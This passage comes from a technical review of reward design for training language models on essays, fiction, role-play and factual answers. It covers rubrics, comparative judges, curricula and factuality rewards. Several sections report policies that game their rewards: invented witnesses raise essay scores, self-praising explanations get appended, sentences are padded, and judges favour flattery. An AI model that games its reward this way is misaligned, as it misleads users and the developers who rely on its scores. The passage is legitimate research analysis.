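| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a rubric written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rating with a rubric written from a reference | 35.9% |
| Rating with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about eight points, and a rubric written from a reference added twelve. The weighting mattered much less. In a related test, leaving out the importance labels raised the score slightly, and leaving out the pitfalls made no difference, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use pitfalls against hallucination. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model writing a rubric has difficulty predicting which errors the policy will make.

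No humans rated the trained model's answers. GPT-4o-mini scored them in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The science model was also tested on a multiple-choice exam, where rubric training beat plain ratings by up to 7%, so its factual knowledge does not seem to have suffered. But a multiple-choice exam can't show whether the model embellishes when it writes its own answers.

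A rubric can even reward fabrication. One of the published science questions asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word doesn't exist (it may be a garbled form of "emulsifiers"), but the rubric gives a weight of 4 out of 5 to explaining how immulcifiers work and providing an example. A response that only pointed out the mistake would lose those points.

### A rubric for an essay on the Lisbon earthquake

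Suppose a user asks for a short essay on why the Lisbon earthquake mattered to European thought. The table scores two essays on a possible rubric, using the same weights. One essay is plain and accurate, and the other is vivid but includes a made-up witness.

| Criterion | Weight | Plain essay | Vivid essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the earthquake, fires and tsunami correctly | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
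| Argues for a view of how far the disaster changed European thought | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Explains accurately how one writer of the time responded | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Answers an objection to its own view | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Has vivid prose | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Contains no witness, quotation or figure that the sources don't support | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Total** | **4.6** | **4.3** | **3.7** |

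Dividing by 4.6 gives rewards of 0.93 and 0.80. An essay with accurate facts but no argument would score lower than both, because it would not meet the second and fourth criteria.

If the judge doesn't notice that the witness is invented, the vivid essay gets the full 4.6, which is 0.3 points more than the plain essay. If the judge does notice, the vivid essay scores 0.6 points less than the plain one. Inventing a witness therefore raises the average reward unless the judge catches at least a third of the inventions.

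Small changes in wording can make this much worse. Suppose the third criterion were "quotes a writer or witness of the time", and the plain essay had no quotation. Its total would fall to 3.6, while the vivid essay would still get 3.7 even if the judge caught its invention every time. The vivid essay would lose 0.9 for the invention but gain 0.7 for the made-up quotation and 0.3 for livelier prose. This can happen because the judge checks each criterion separately, and Gunjal and colleagues recommend criteria that make sense on their own. The safest wording is one that only a true statement can satisfy.

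### When the writer learns the rubric

A model's score on a fixed rubric can also keep rising after its writing has stopped improving. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed rubric to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to write short fiction. The training reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the stories' win rate against the untrained model levelled off within a few hundred steps. The trained model repeated phrases more often, and some of its stories contained stray words in other languages. In separate runs that rewarded only one criterion, such as plot coherence, the score for that criterion kept rising while overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell.

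Their alternative makes two changes. The first is to compare stories instead of scoring them one at a time. The policy writes eight stories for a prompt, and the judge compares every pair on one criterion. A story that beats five of its seven rivals gets a reward of 5/7, or 0.71. Unlike absolute scores, these rewards can't all approach the maximum, because every win for one story is a loss for another.

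The second change is a curriculum that starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight and the older ones split the rest equally, so with five criteria, the newest counts for 0.5 and each of the others for 0.125. The reward changes at about the time the policy would start to exploit it.

The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. This can work only if a model recognises good stories better than it writes them. To test that, Motwani and colleagues had the model write several stories and pick the best. GPT-5.2 preferred these picks to stories the model had written in one attempt more than half the time, even when the model had only two stories to choose from. DeepSeek-V4 uses the current policy as its own judge. A frozen copy has the advantage that its standards can't shift to suit changes in the policy's writing.

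Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. The comparison with a fixed rubric relies only on judge models. The table gives GPT-5.2's verdicts on fiction, as win rates against the untrained model, and the improvement in HealthBench score.

| Reward | Fiction | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% | +8.3% |
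| Curriculum, absolute scores | 55.7% | +13.4% |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6% | – |
| Curriculum and comparisons | 73.9% | +14.6% |

Nearly all the improvement on fiction came from comparing stories, while most of the improvement on medical questions came from the curriculum. Motwani and colleagues sensibly explain that an absolute score is informative when a judge can check whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, but that the clarity of a plot is easier to judge by comparison. A historical essay raises both kinds of question, so it probably needs both absolute scores and comparisons.

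The full method also preserved 93% of the policy's original entropy, compared with 73% for the fixed rubric. This is encouraging but doesn't establish originality, since a policy could vary its sentences a lot and still reuse the same character names. The fiction tests didn't measure factual accuracy, since short stories don't need that check.

### Judges that write before they score

The reward model in *Rewarding Creativity* writes an analysis of two stories, covering qualities such as coherence, originality and emotional engagement, before it picks the better one. Its training data came from more than 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared without giving reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied reasons by analysing each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept about 1,400 pairs for which both verdicts matched the screenwriters' choice.

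The researchers first trained the reward model to imitate those analyses. They then trained it on the remaining pairs, and on others where several strong models agreed, giving it +1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one. They could use a verifiable reward because a prediction of which story a screenwriter preferred can be checked, even though a story itself has no correct answer.

On 500 new pairs, the largest version agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 54.1% for a conventional reward model built on the same 32-billion-parameter base. The conventional model is a weak baseline because its score is so close to chance, and such models have done much better on Reddit stories.

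The researchers then used their judge to train a 72-billion-parameter story model, and people compared its writing with other models' on 300 prompts. They preferred it to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1% of comparisons and preferred Gemini's in 25.4%. They also preferred it in 62.7% of comparisons with a version that differed only in being trained with the conventional reward model. The prompts included character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next, so this design is the closest of these to role-play. The researchers did not measure factual accuracy.

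Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained a similar judge. The judge writes principles for the particular request, then a critique of two answers, then a score out of ten for each. Because it can only compare answers, Jia and colleagues turn its comparisons into rewards by picking one output at random from each group as a temporary reference and comparing the whole group with it. Outputs that beat the reference get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1. If the reference is unusually good or bad, nearly every output gets the same advantage, so training drops groups that are too lopsided. In a group of 16, it keeps a split of 12 to 4 but drops one of 13 to 3.

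*Rewarding Creativity* uses the same conversion. The conversion ignores the size of the scores, which avoids GRPO's division by the standard deviation but still treats near-ties like clear wins. In the example of the four equally good rain poems, the judge scores one a tenth of a point higher for its metaphor. If a plain poem is the reference, the poem with the metaphor gets +1 and the others get −1, the same as if it had won by five points.

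The judge in *Writing-Zero* was less accurate than a conventional reward model that Jia and colleagues had trained on more data, choosing the preferred text in 57.5% of creative-writing pairs compared with 64.7%. But the policy trained with the judge was much better. The policy trained with the conventional model produced some gibberish and began to append explanations of how well its text met the request. These explanations grew to 22% of its average output, compared with under 5% for the policy trained with the judge.

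That policy nevertheless scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, where a model grades the writing, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.55. A gain on WritingBench is therefore weak evidence of better writing unless people also judge the writing to be better.

The human evaluation is less impressive than the contrast in outputs. It tested a second model, trained the same way but from a version that had already learned to write by imitation. On 166 requests, evaluators judged it better than its starting point 47 times, worse 13 times and the same 106 times. Against a model trained with the conventional reward, it won 28 times and lost 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jia and colleagues also changed the reward model and the training algorithm together, so it isn't clear which change prevented the self-praise. They didn't test factual accuracy.

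### Quality with conditions attached

When a user asks for a poem of at most 40 words, a good metaphor shouldn't make up for exceeding the limit. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines two judges for such requests. A conventional reward model, trained on 200,000 human-labelled pairs, scores writing quality. A second language model turns the user's requirements into a checklist, and an output passes only if it meets every requirement.

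Averaging the two results would let excellent prose make up for a broken rule. RLMR instead subtracts a penalty from every output that fails the checklist, large enough to bring even the best of them below the group's mean:

$$\delta = \frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of outputs, $k$ is the number that break a rule, $r_{\max}$ is the highest quality score among the rule-breaking outputs, and $\gamma$ is how far below the mean those outputs must score. Suppose three poems score 7, 4 and 8, but the third is too long. If $\gamma$ is 1, the penalty is $(24 + 3 - 19)/2 = 4$.

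| Poem | Quality score | Advantage | Score after penalty | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, within the limit | 7 | +0.39 | 7 | +1.41 |
| Weak, within the limit | 4 | −1.37 | 4 | −0.71 |
| Best, but too long | 8 | +0.98 | 4 | −0.71 |

With the penalty, training makes only the good short poem more likely, whereas without it training would favour the poem that is too long. Liao and colleagues discard any group in which every poem breaks the limit, because it contains nothing suitable to reinforce.

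In the RLMR experiments with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, each judge did harm when used alone. Training on quality alone pushed the average output past 1,400 tokens and lowered the share of checkable instructions the model followed from 83.4% to 80.4%. Training on the checklist alone lowered its WritingBench score from 6.14 to 5.73. RLMR raised instruction following to 86.7% and the WritingBench score to 7.93, and also did better than a simple average of the two judges. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a similar result in which combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

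People also compared outputs for 200 prompts. They preferred RLMR to the quality-only model in 45.5% of cases and to the simple average in 33.5%; the rest were ties or losses. (The paper's abstract gives a human win rate of 72.75%, which matches neither figure.) The evaluators' scale for content quality combined factual accuracy with logic, depth and relevance, so the results are weak evidence about accuracy alone.

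In one of the printed examples, a doctor asks for a reply to a former patient's thank-you letter but doesn't give the patient's name. The quality-only model invents one and addresses the letter to "Ms Wang", while both models trained with the checklist leave a blank. Liao and colleagues mark the quality-only model's letter down for omitting a required sentence but don't mention the invented name. One letter isn't enough evidence that a quality reward encourages invention, but it does show a gap in the checklist, which covered only what the doctor had spelled out. Few users think to ask a model not to make up names.

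### Judges that change with the writer

As a policy improves, it corrects some faults and develops others, so a judge trained on its early work can become less useful. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, train a critic alongside the writer. Both start as the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and training alternates between them for three rounds:

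1. The writer produces a draft, and the critic writes four different critiques of it. The writer then revises the draft four times, using one critique each time.
2. A larger judge model reads the draft, critique and revision together. It gives a high score if the critique identified a real weakness, the writer followed the advice, and that part of the text improved. GRPO trains the critic on these scores.
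3. The writer learns from pairs in which a judge that hasn't seen the critique prefers the revision to the draft.

The judge has to read all three texts because a writer can improve a draft while ignoring the advice. In one test, revising without a critique raised the WritingBench score by 0.97 points out of 100. Revising with a critique of a different text raised it by 0.55, and revising with the critique written for that draft raised it by 2.78. The trained critic also gave more useful feedback than a 120-billion-parameter model without this training.

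Three students compared two writing models' responses to 50 prompts. One model's critic had changed along with it, while the other's had trained in a single stage. By majority vote, the students preferred the first model on 36 prompts and the second on 5, with 8 ties.

Kim and colleagues also trained models to write research reports, and this experiment came closer than the others to checking long texts for truth. A judge model compared each report with a list of key points from reference material. The share of key points that the reports supported rose from 71.9% to 76.1%, and the share they contradicted fell from 1.15% to 1.03%, so the reports became more complete without becoming less accurate on those points. But the judge would not have counted a made-up quotation as an error unless it contradicted a key point.

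Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, update the rubric instead of a critic. They started by asking judge models to compare sections of good academic papers with language models' attempts to write the same sections. The judges preferred the language models' versions between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time. With rubrics written by GPT-5.6, the language models' versions won every time.

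The rubrics caused this because they listed the paper's main claims, methods and results and gave points for each one a section mentioned. A model could score well by covering the whole paper in its introduction, while the human author lost points for what they had deliberately left out. The same reward for completeness could explain why DeepSeek-R1 added context to its summaries, but here the criteria explicitly rewarded completeness.

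To find better criteria, Li and colleagues had another model repeatedly revise the instructions for writing rubrics. In each round, they gave it the gap between the scores of human and model-written sections, along with the current rubrics' failures, and it revised the instructions to try to raise the human sections' scores relative to the models'. After several rounds, the average score of the human sections had risen from 3.4 to 5.0, and that of the models' sections had fallen from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics reward economy, careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose. Li and colleagues then used them to train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and searched again for the remaining differences between its writing and people's.

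Rubrics found this way might detect machine habits instead of bad writing. Some evidence against this is that high-quality human papers scored 1.39 points above GPT-5.6's attempts, while weaker ones scored only 0.37 above. But the policy learned to exploit the rubrics. After one round of training, it scored above the human level on the first set of rubrics, but its score on the second set had fallen from 10.4 to 7.0. A second round of training fixed this.

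In a separate run on story-writing, the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 for the human authors. The judge still gave the stories high scores. An extra reward, which a program computed from features such as sentence length and punctuation, reduced the average to 20 words without lowering the rubric score.

In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. The tests were small and the researchers had an interest in the outcome, but the margins are large. They compared the trained model only with the original, so the results don't show that readers would notice a difference between learned rubrics and ordinary ones.

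The method worked least well on the most factual task, writing sections of Wikipedia articles from only a title and a heading. The trained model's score rose from 2.7 to 4.0, on a scale where human text scores 10. GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues attribute the weak result partly to the judge they used in training. The model may also have lacked the necessary facts, which no rubric could have supplied.

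### Choosing for a poem, a role-play and an essay

For a poem, a designer should have the judge compare several attempts by the same policy, one criterion at a time, and change the criteria as training goes on. Comparison made the biggest difference in fiction, and changing the criteria makes it harder for the policy to rely on one trick. None of these experiments tested poetry separately, but a poem has even less that can be checked than a story does. A checklist like RLMR's should cover length and form. The main danger is that the poems all end up alike, and these rewards do little to prevent that. The designer could add a separate reward for differing from the rest of the group, using the measure that Li, Zhang and colleagues illustrate with jokes about programming.

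A role-play needs a judge that reads the character's profile and the conversation so far, and writes its analysis before choosing. A reply that contradicts the profile should fail, however charming it is. For example, if the profile says that a lighthouse keeper's brother drowned, a reply in which he comes to dinner should fail, but the keeper can invent any childhood memory that fits. The evidence for this design comes from single passages of fiction, and contradictions in a long conversation may be harder to catch. Overall appeal would be a risky criterion, because judge models score flattery highly, and training on their scores might gradually make a hostile character pleasant.

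An essay needs the most complicated reward. A rubric written from sources can cover the facts, with a yes or no for each, while comparisons are better for judging the argument and the prose. The rubric should give credit for leaving out what doesn't matter, or the policy will learn to cram in facts. Accuracy should be a condition for any reward instead of one weight among several, since in the Lisbon example a change of wording was enough to make an invention increase the reward even though it was detected. The judge needs to be given the sources, and should preferably come from a different model family than the writer, so that it shares fewer of the writer's gaps in knowledge.

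## How can a reward punish false claims without punishing imagination?

If a developer took away a point for every statement that no source supports, a biography of Marie Curie would improve, because the model would lose a point for inventing a remark to her sister. But the story about the lighthouse keeper would be ruined, since no source supports the keeper, the storm or the drowned brother. Rewarding accuracy alone doesn't work for the biography either, because the model can satisfy it by writing only that Marie Curie was a scientist. Researchers have done much more to keep models from saying too little than to protect fiction, so most of the evidence comes from factual questions.

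### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write long factual answers. Their reward relies on VeriScore, which splits an answer into separate claims, searches Google for evidence on each, and uses a language model to check whether the evidence supports it. The original tool took about two minutes per answer, far too slow for reinforcement learning, so the researchers ran the steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

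An answer in the wrong format gets −1. Any other answer gets

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ is the number that the evidence supports. $B$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the untrained model's, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much the last two terms matter.

The first term measures precision, the share of claims that are supported. A policy could raise it by stating only a few safe facts, so the second term rewards each additional supported claim, though the logarithm makes the twentieth add less than the second. But the policy can earn both rewards with supported claims about any subject. In an early experiment, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. The third term discourages this,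 because a judge should give a higher rating to an answer that is about Wildes. The judge could still reward invented details, but those would lower the precision score.

The researchers trained versions with different combinations of terms and averaged the results over six sets of questions. They used GPT-4o as the judge to measure the win rate against the untrained model.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
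|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The relevance term affected answer quality most. Without it, the model stated more true facts than it had before training, but GPT-4o usually preferred the untrained model's answers. The detail term was optional, and the paper's main model was trained without it. Even rewarding precision alone didn't make the model say less, perhaps because of the 1 in the denominator. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also rewards detail, so an answer with one true claim scores 1/2 and an answer with 50 true claims scores 50/51.

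The relevance term is worth only 0.1, so a large difference in precision can outweigh it. An answer with 40 correct facts about immigration law would earn 40/41, or 0.98. An answer about Wildes with 15 of its 20 claims supported would earn 15/21 plus 0.1, or 0.81. The method presumably worked because four answers from one policy to the same question rarely differ that much in precision.

Reinforcement learning also did better than training on fixed preference pairs. When the researchers chose pairs by precision and trained with DPO, the share of supported claims reached 67.8%, but the win rate fell to 37.8%. No one checked these results by hand, because doing so for long answers is expensive.

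### R1 and V3 on long answers

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also ran R1 and V3 on the six sets of questions. The evidence supported 55.0% of V3's claims and 44.7% of R1's. R1 also made fewer supported claims per answer, 27.0 compared with V3's 30.7. On biographies, both models made roughly 60 claims per answer, and the evidence supported about 24 of V3's and 19 of R1's.

Compared with the summaries and short quizzes, this is stronger evidence that R1 makes more false statements than V3, although the search may have missed support for some true claims. It also counts against the idea that R1 had mainly learned to add true context, since that should have raised its number of supported claims. The comparison can't show which part of R1's training was responsible. GPT-4o, judging overall quality, preferred R1's answers to V3's in 55.0% of comparisons, so it did not penalise the extra errors enough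 to favour V3.

### All or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler reward. A program retrieves passages from web pages the researchers had saved for each prompt, and a language model checks the whole answer against them. The reward is 1 if the language model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, with this reward and with two others.

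| Reward | Unsupported claims, long answers | Unsupported claims, biographies | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 61.9% | 76.2% | 54.7 |
| Judge's rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 80.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 51.7% | 42.2 |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 45.8% | 53.9 |

The second row is direct evidence that training on a judge's overall rating can make a model less accurate. The increase in errors is small, but it appeared on both sets of long-answer questions, and again when the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model. The judge seems to have given little weight to errors. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the score by only 0.1. Under the same reward, wrong answers to short questions became slightly rarer, so the loss of accuracy was limited to long answers, where the model has room to elaborate. The training prompts all called for facts,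 so the model could have become less accurate without carrying over a habit from writing fiction.

The all-or-nothing reward cut unsupported claims the most and hardly changed the AlpacaEval score. In biographies, the model dropped mostly incorrect claims. The total number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

Adding a detail never raises this reward, since an extra claim can only introduce a contradiction. The penalty for drifting from the original model keeps the answers informative. When the researchers set that penalty too low, the policy wrote short, uninformative answers. The method therefore needs a starting model that already writes well, and it does nothing to improve the writing.

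When the same checker instead rated factuality from 0 to 10, which might seem fairer to a long essay with one small mistake, the policy learned to exploit the checker's preference for certain styles of answer.

### Making room for "I don't know"

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else teaches a model to guess. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer.

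Suppose the policy answers a question four times, giving three wrong answers and one "I don't know". If the reward treats declining as a failure, all four score −1, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. With the three-way reward, declining gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If instead two answers are correct, one is wrong and one is "I don't know", declining gets −0.30. Training therefore encourages the policy to decline when its wrong answers outnumber its right ones, which matches the 50% threshold for a one-point penalty.

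The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents to consult.

| Reward | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right or wrong | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three-way reward reduced correct answers by 3.7 points and wrong answers by 20.1 points compared with the right-or-wrong reward. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model declined to answer 84.5% of the time. It still attempted nearly all school mathematics problems, declining only 2.7%, and solved slightly more than before, whereas a model that had learned to decline by imitation declined 91.3%.

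Zero also seems to be about the right reward for declining. With a reward of −0.5, wrong answers rose to 26.9%. With +0.5, they fell to 15.8%, but the model declined a third of the questions. Wei and colleagues also tried giving +1 for declining any question that the untrained model had failed 256 times in a row. This did slightly worse than always giving zero for declining, perhaps because the list of those questions went out of date as the model learned.

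A biographer rarely needs to decline the whole task, but often needs to leave out a detail. The same scale could apply to single claims, with +1 for a true one, 0 for leaving it out and −1 for a false one. Some researchers have scored the sentences in a chain of thought in a similar way.

### Checking the chain of thought

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, split the model's reasoning into small facts and check each against Wikipedia. Leaving aside a point for correct formatting, the reward is

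$$R = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -1 + \min(N/15,\ 1) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

where $N$ is the number of facts that Wikipedia supports. A wrong answer with nine supported facts gets −0.4 instead of −1. The formula counts true facts but never subtracts false ones, so a chain with 15 true facts and 15 inventions scores the same as one with only the true facts. It also ignores the facts altogether when the answer is correct.

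The results are correspondingly weak. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 rose from 33.1 to 38.2 on TruthfulQA after training first on examples of good reasoning and then with the fact reward. With the same examples and a reward for formatting alone, it reached 36.8. Adding the fact reward to the rewards for format and correctness raised scores on the three factual tests by about half a point at most. When the model had not trained on the examples, adding the fact reward cut the number of problems it solved in a 30-problem mathematics competition from six to two. Ren and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the rewards conflicted, though the test is very small.

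Li and Ng's method, FSPO, scores each sentence of the reasoning against supplied evidence. A sentence gets +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if the evidence does neither. The reward for the whole output is the answer's score plus the average sentence score. FSPO then flips the sign of the advantage for contradicted sentences in outputs with a positive advantage, and for supported sentences in outputs with a negative advantage. For example, if the only output that correctly places Curie's birth in Warsaw also claims, against the evidence, that she studied in Kraków, training discourages the sentence about Kraków and reinforces the rest of the output.

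With this method, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model improved from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval and from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA. It also improved from 65.2% to 89.5% on school mathematics, so the method did not weaken reasoning to improve accuracy. These gains are measured against a model with no post-training, and ordinary reinforcement learning would have produced some of them.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to faithfulness, using small models that answer questions about a supplied text. The paper shows that a faithful final answer is poor evidence of faithful reasoning. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 answered questions about news articles, 67% of its answers were faithful to the article, but only 6% of its chains of thought were free of unfaithful sentences.

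When the final answer is correct, FaithRL gives each faithful sentence in the reasoning +1 and each unfaithful one −1. If the answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1. When a checker finds an unfaithful sentence, FaithRL also cuts the reasoning at that point and has the policy continue from the last faithful sentence. The original and new versions share a beginning, so any difference in reward comes from what follows.

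The small model's share of faithful answers rose from 66.2% to 79.8% on average across five datasets, and its accuracy score rose from 44.9 to 62.3. Rewarding only the final answer raised faithfulness almost as much, to 77.3%, but lowered accuracy to 38.7. FSPO reached 69.5% faithfulness and an accuracy score of 54.2. The gains were smaller for better models. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, faithfulness rose only from 90.1% to 91.5%.

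The policy also exploited the sentence scores by writing true sentences that added nothing. Nie and colleagues then penalized sentences that closely resembled earlier ones. This penalty is sensible for reasoning, but it would also punish the refrain of a ballad. They acknowledge that they haven't established that the method works for long-form writing.

In writing, what would matter most is how the reward scores sentences that the evidence doesn't mention. If they score −1, as in FaithRL, the lighthouse keeper's brother counts as an error. If they score 0, as in FSPO, the brother isn't penalized, but neither is Curie's invented remark, because no source contradicts it. No single score suits both cases, because the right score depends on whether the writer presents the sentence as fact.

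### Adding and multiplying

A reward for writing also has to measure quality, and the result depends on how a developer combines the quality and accuracy scores. Suppose a judge scores two answers about the Lisbon earthquake for quality out of 10, and a checker scores each for accuracy from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Quality | Accuracy | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid and mostly false | 9 | 0.3 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
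| Plain and mostly true | 6 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 5.4 |

The false answer gets the higher reward if the developer adds the scores, and the true one does if the developer multiplies them. If these are the only two outputs in the group, GRPO gives the higher-reward answer +1 and the other −1 whatever the margin, so choosing between adding and multiplying reverses the training signal.

Addition fails here partly because accuracy can contribute at most one point, while quality can contribute ten. If the developer multiplied accuracy by 10 before adding (any weight above 5 is enough), the true answer would win by 15 to 12. Multiplying the two scores makes it hard for a very inaccurate answer to score well, but high quality can still make up for some errors. A vivid answer with an accuracy of 0.7 would score 6.3 and beat the plain one. To prevent that, the developer would need a rule, such as giving no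 reward to any answer with an accuracy below 0.85.

Multiplying quality by accuracy works badly for fiction. Suppose the story about the lighthouse keeper has a quality of 9, but the checker finds support for only a tenth of its statements, mostly those about tides and lamps. The story scores 0.9. A dull story that recites the history of a real lighthouse, with a quality of 4 and an accuracy of 0.8, scores 3.2. Training on this reward would teach a model to recite facts when asked for a story. Requiring a minimum accuracy would be even harsher, because the better story would get no reward.

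### Deciding what to check

The simplest solution is to classify the prompt before scoring anything. Let $q$ be quality, $a$ accuracy, and $s$ a switch that is 1 for factual prompts and 0 for fiction:

$$r = q \cdot a^{s}$$

For a biography, the reward is quality times $a$. For a story, it is quality alone, because $a^0 = 1$. The switch depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every output in a group and the policy can't manipulate it.

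How well a language model can sort prompts is less clear. Chen, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4.1 search WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, for examples whose responses contained checkable facts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues looked for fact-seeking questions in the same collection, but found so many poor ones that they had Llama 4 write 7,000 new prompts instead. Both teams were only choosing training data, so they could discard doubtful cases. A switch has to label every prompt, including doubtful ones such as a request for a bedtime story about Marie Curie.

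Another option is to check only the claims that the text offers as fact. A model would extract the claims, mark which ones a reader would take as true of the real world, and check those. This could handle a story followed by a factual note on its setting, which a single label for the prompt cannot. The scoring formula would need a small change, because the precision term from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* would give zero to a story with no factual claims ($F = 0$ and $T = 0$). Such a story should get full marks because it presents nothing false as fact.

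However, the policy can influence this kind of check, because the marking depends on what the policy writes. It might learn to introduce Curie's invented remark with "legend has it", which turns a claim about Curie into a claim about a legend. The checker would then have to treat the legend's existence as a factual claim and check whether anyone had ever told it.

A rubric can require accuracy in only part of a task. For a bedtime story about Marie Curie, it might require her discoveries and prizes to be right but allow invented conversations with her sister. This is more precise than applying one accuracy setting to the whole prompt, but each prompt needs a good rubric, and a careless one could require facts that don't exist.

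### Historical fiction and literary criticism

Mixed tasks probably need different kinds of checks as well as different amounts. The existing rewards already use two kinds, as VeriScore checks for support and the all-or-nothing reward checks for contradictions. The table shows one way a developer might assign them.

| Task | What to check | What to leave free |
|---|---|---|
| Short story | Only what the user has specified | Everything else |
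| Historical novel | Contradictions of the historical record | Invented people, private talk, motives |
| Biography | Support for every factual claim | Selection, order, tone |
| Literary criticism | Exact wording of quotations, support for dates and attributions | Interpretation |

In fiction, a reward can penalize contradictions of the historical record without penalizing invented details. In a novel set in Lisbon in 1755, readers accept an invented baker who loses her shop in the fires and a real minister who says things to her that nobody recorded. They would object if the earthquake struck in the wrong year, unless they had asked for an alternative history. Checking only for contradictions would be too lenient for a biography, where the minister's invented words would be a fabrication.

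A reward for an essay on Voltaire's poem about the Lisbon earthquake can be strict about quotations and still leave interpretation open. An essay could argue that the poem attacks Providence or that it attacks only complacent philosophers, and a checker should not mark either reading as false. But a program can search the poem for each quotation, which is probably as close to a verifiable reward as literary criticism can get. The program would have to allow for omissions, old spellings and different translations, and it wouldn't detect a genuine line quoted misleadingly. The policy could avoid the check by quoting nothing, so the rubric should also require quotations.

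These assignments are a proposal. Researchers do not seem to have trained a model on historical fiction or criticism with rewards of this kind.

### Does accuracy cost creativity?

Few studies measure factuality and creative quality in the same trained model. None of the experiments with factuality rewards described here tested stories or poems. In the closest experiment, by Chen, Asai and colleagues, the all-or-nothing reward left AlpacaEval scores almost unchanged. But that benchmark covers general chatbot requests, so a model could keep its score while its fiction became duller.

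*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) tested models before and after applying several methods for reducing hallucination. Some methods increased divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas, while others decreased it, although the researchers had expected creativity to fall. The methods largely preserved convergent thinking, the ability to solve a problem correctly. Whether reducing hallucination also reduces creativity therefore seems to depend on the method. The study looked at generating scientific hypotheses, which is quite different from writing fiction.

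*Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (Glazer, Orgad et al., 2026) studied two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It identified the ten components in each model that contributed most to creative scores on story-writing tests, then replaced each component's output with its average value. For several of the ten, this improved accuracy on factual questions far more than doing the same to randomly chosen components.

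They also compared the models' internal activations when writing stories from creative instructions and from ordinary ones. Adding the difference to the activations made stories more surprising and trivia answers less accurate, and subtracting it had the opposite effects. The difference had a similar direction to the one separating wrong answers from right ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 in one model and 0.69 in the other (1 would mean the same direction).

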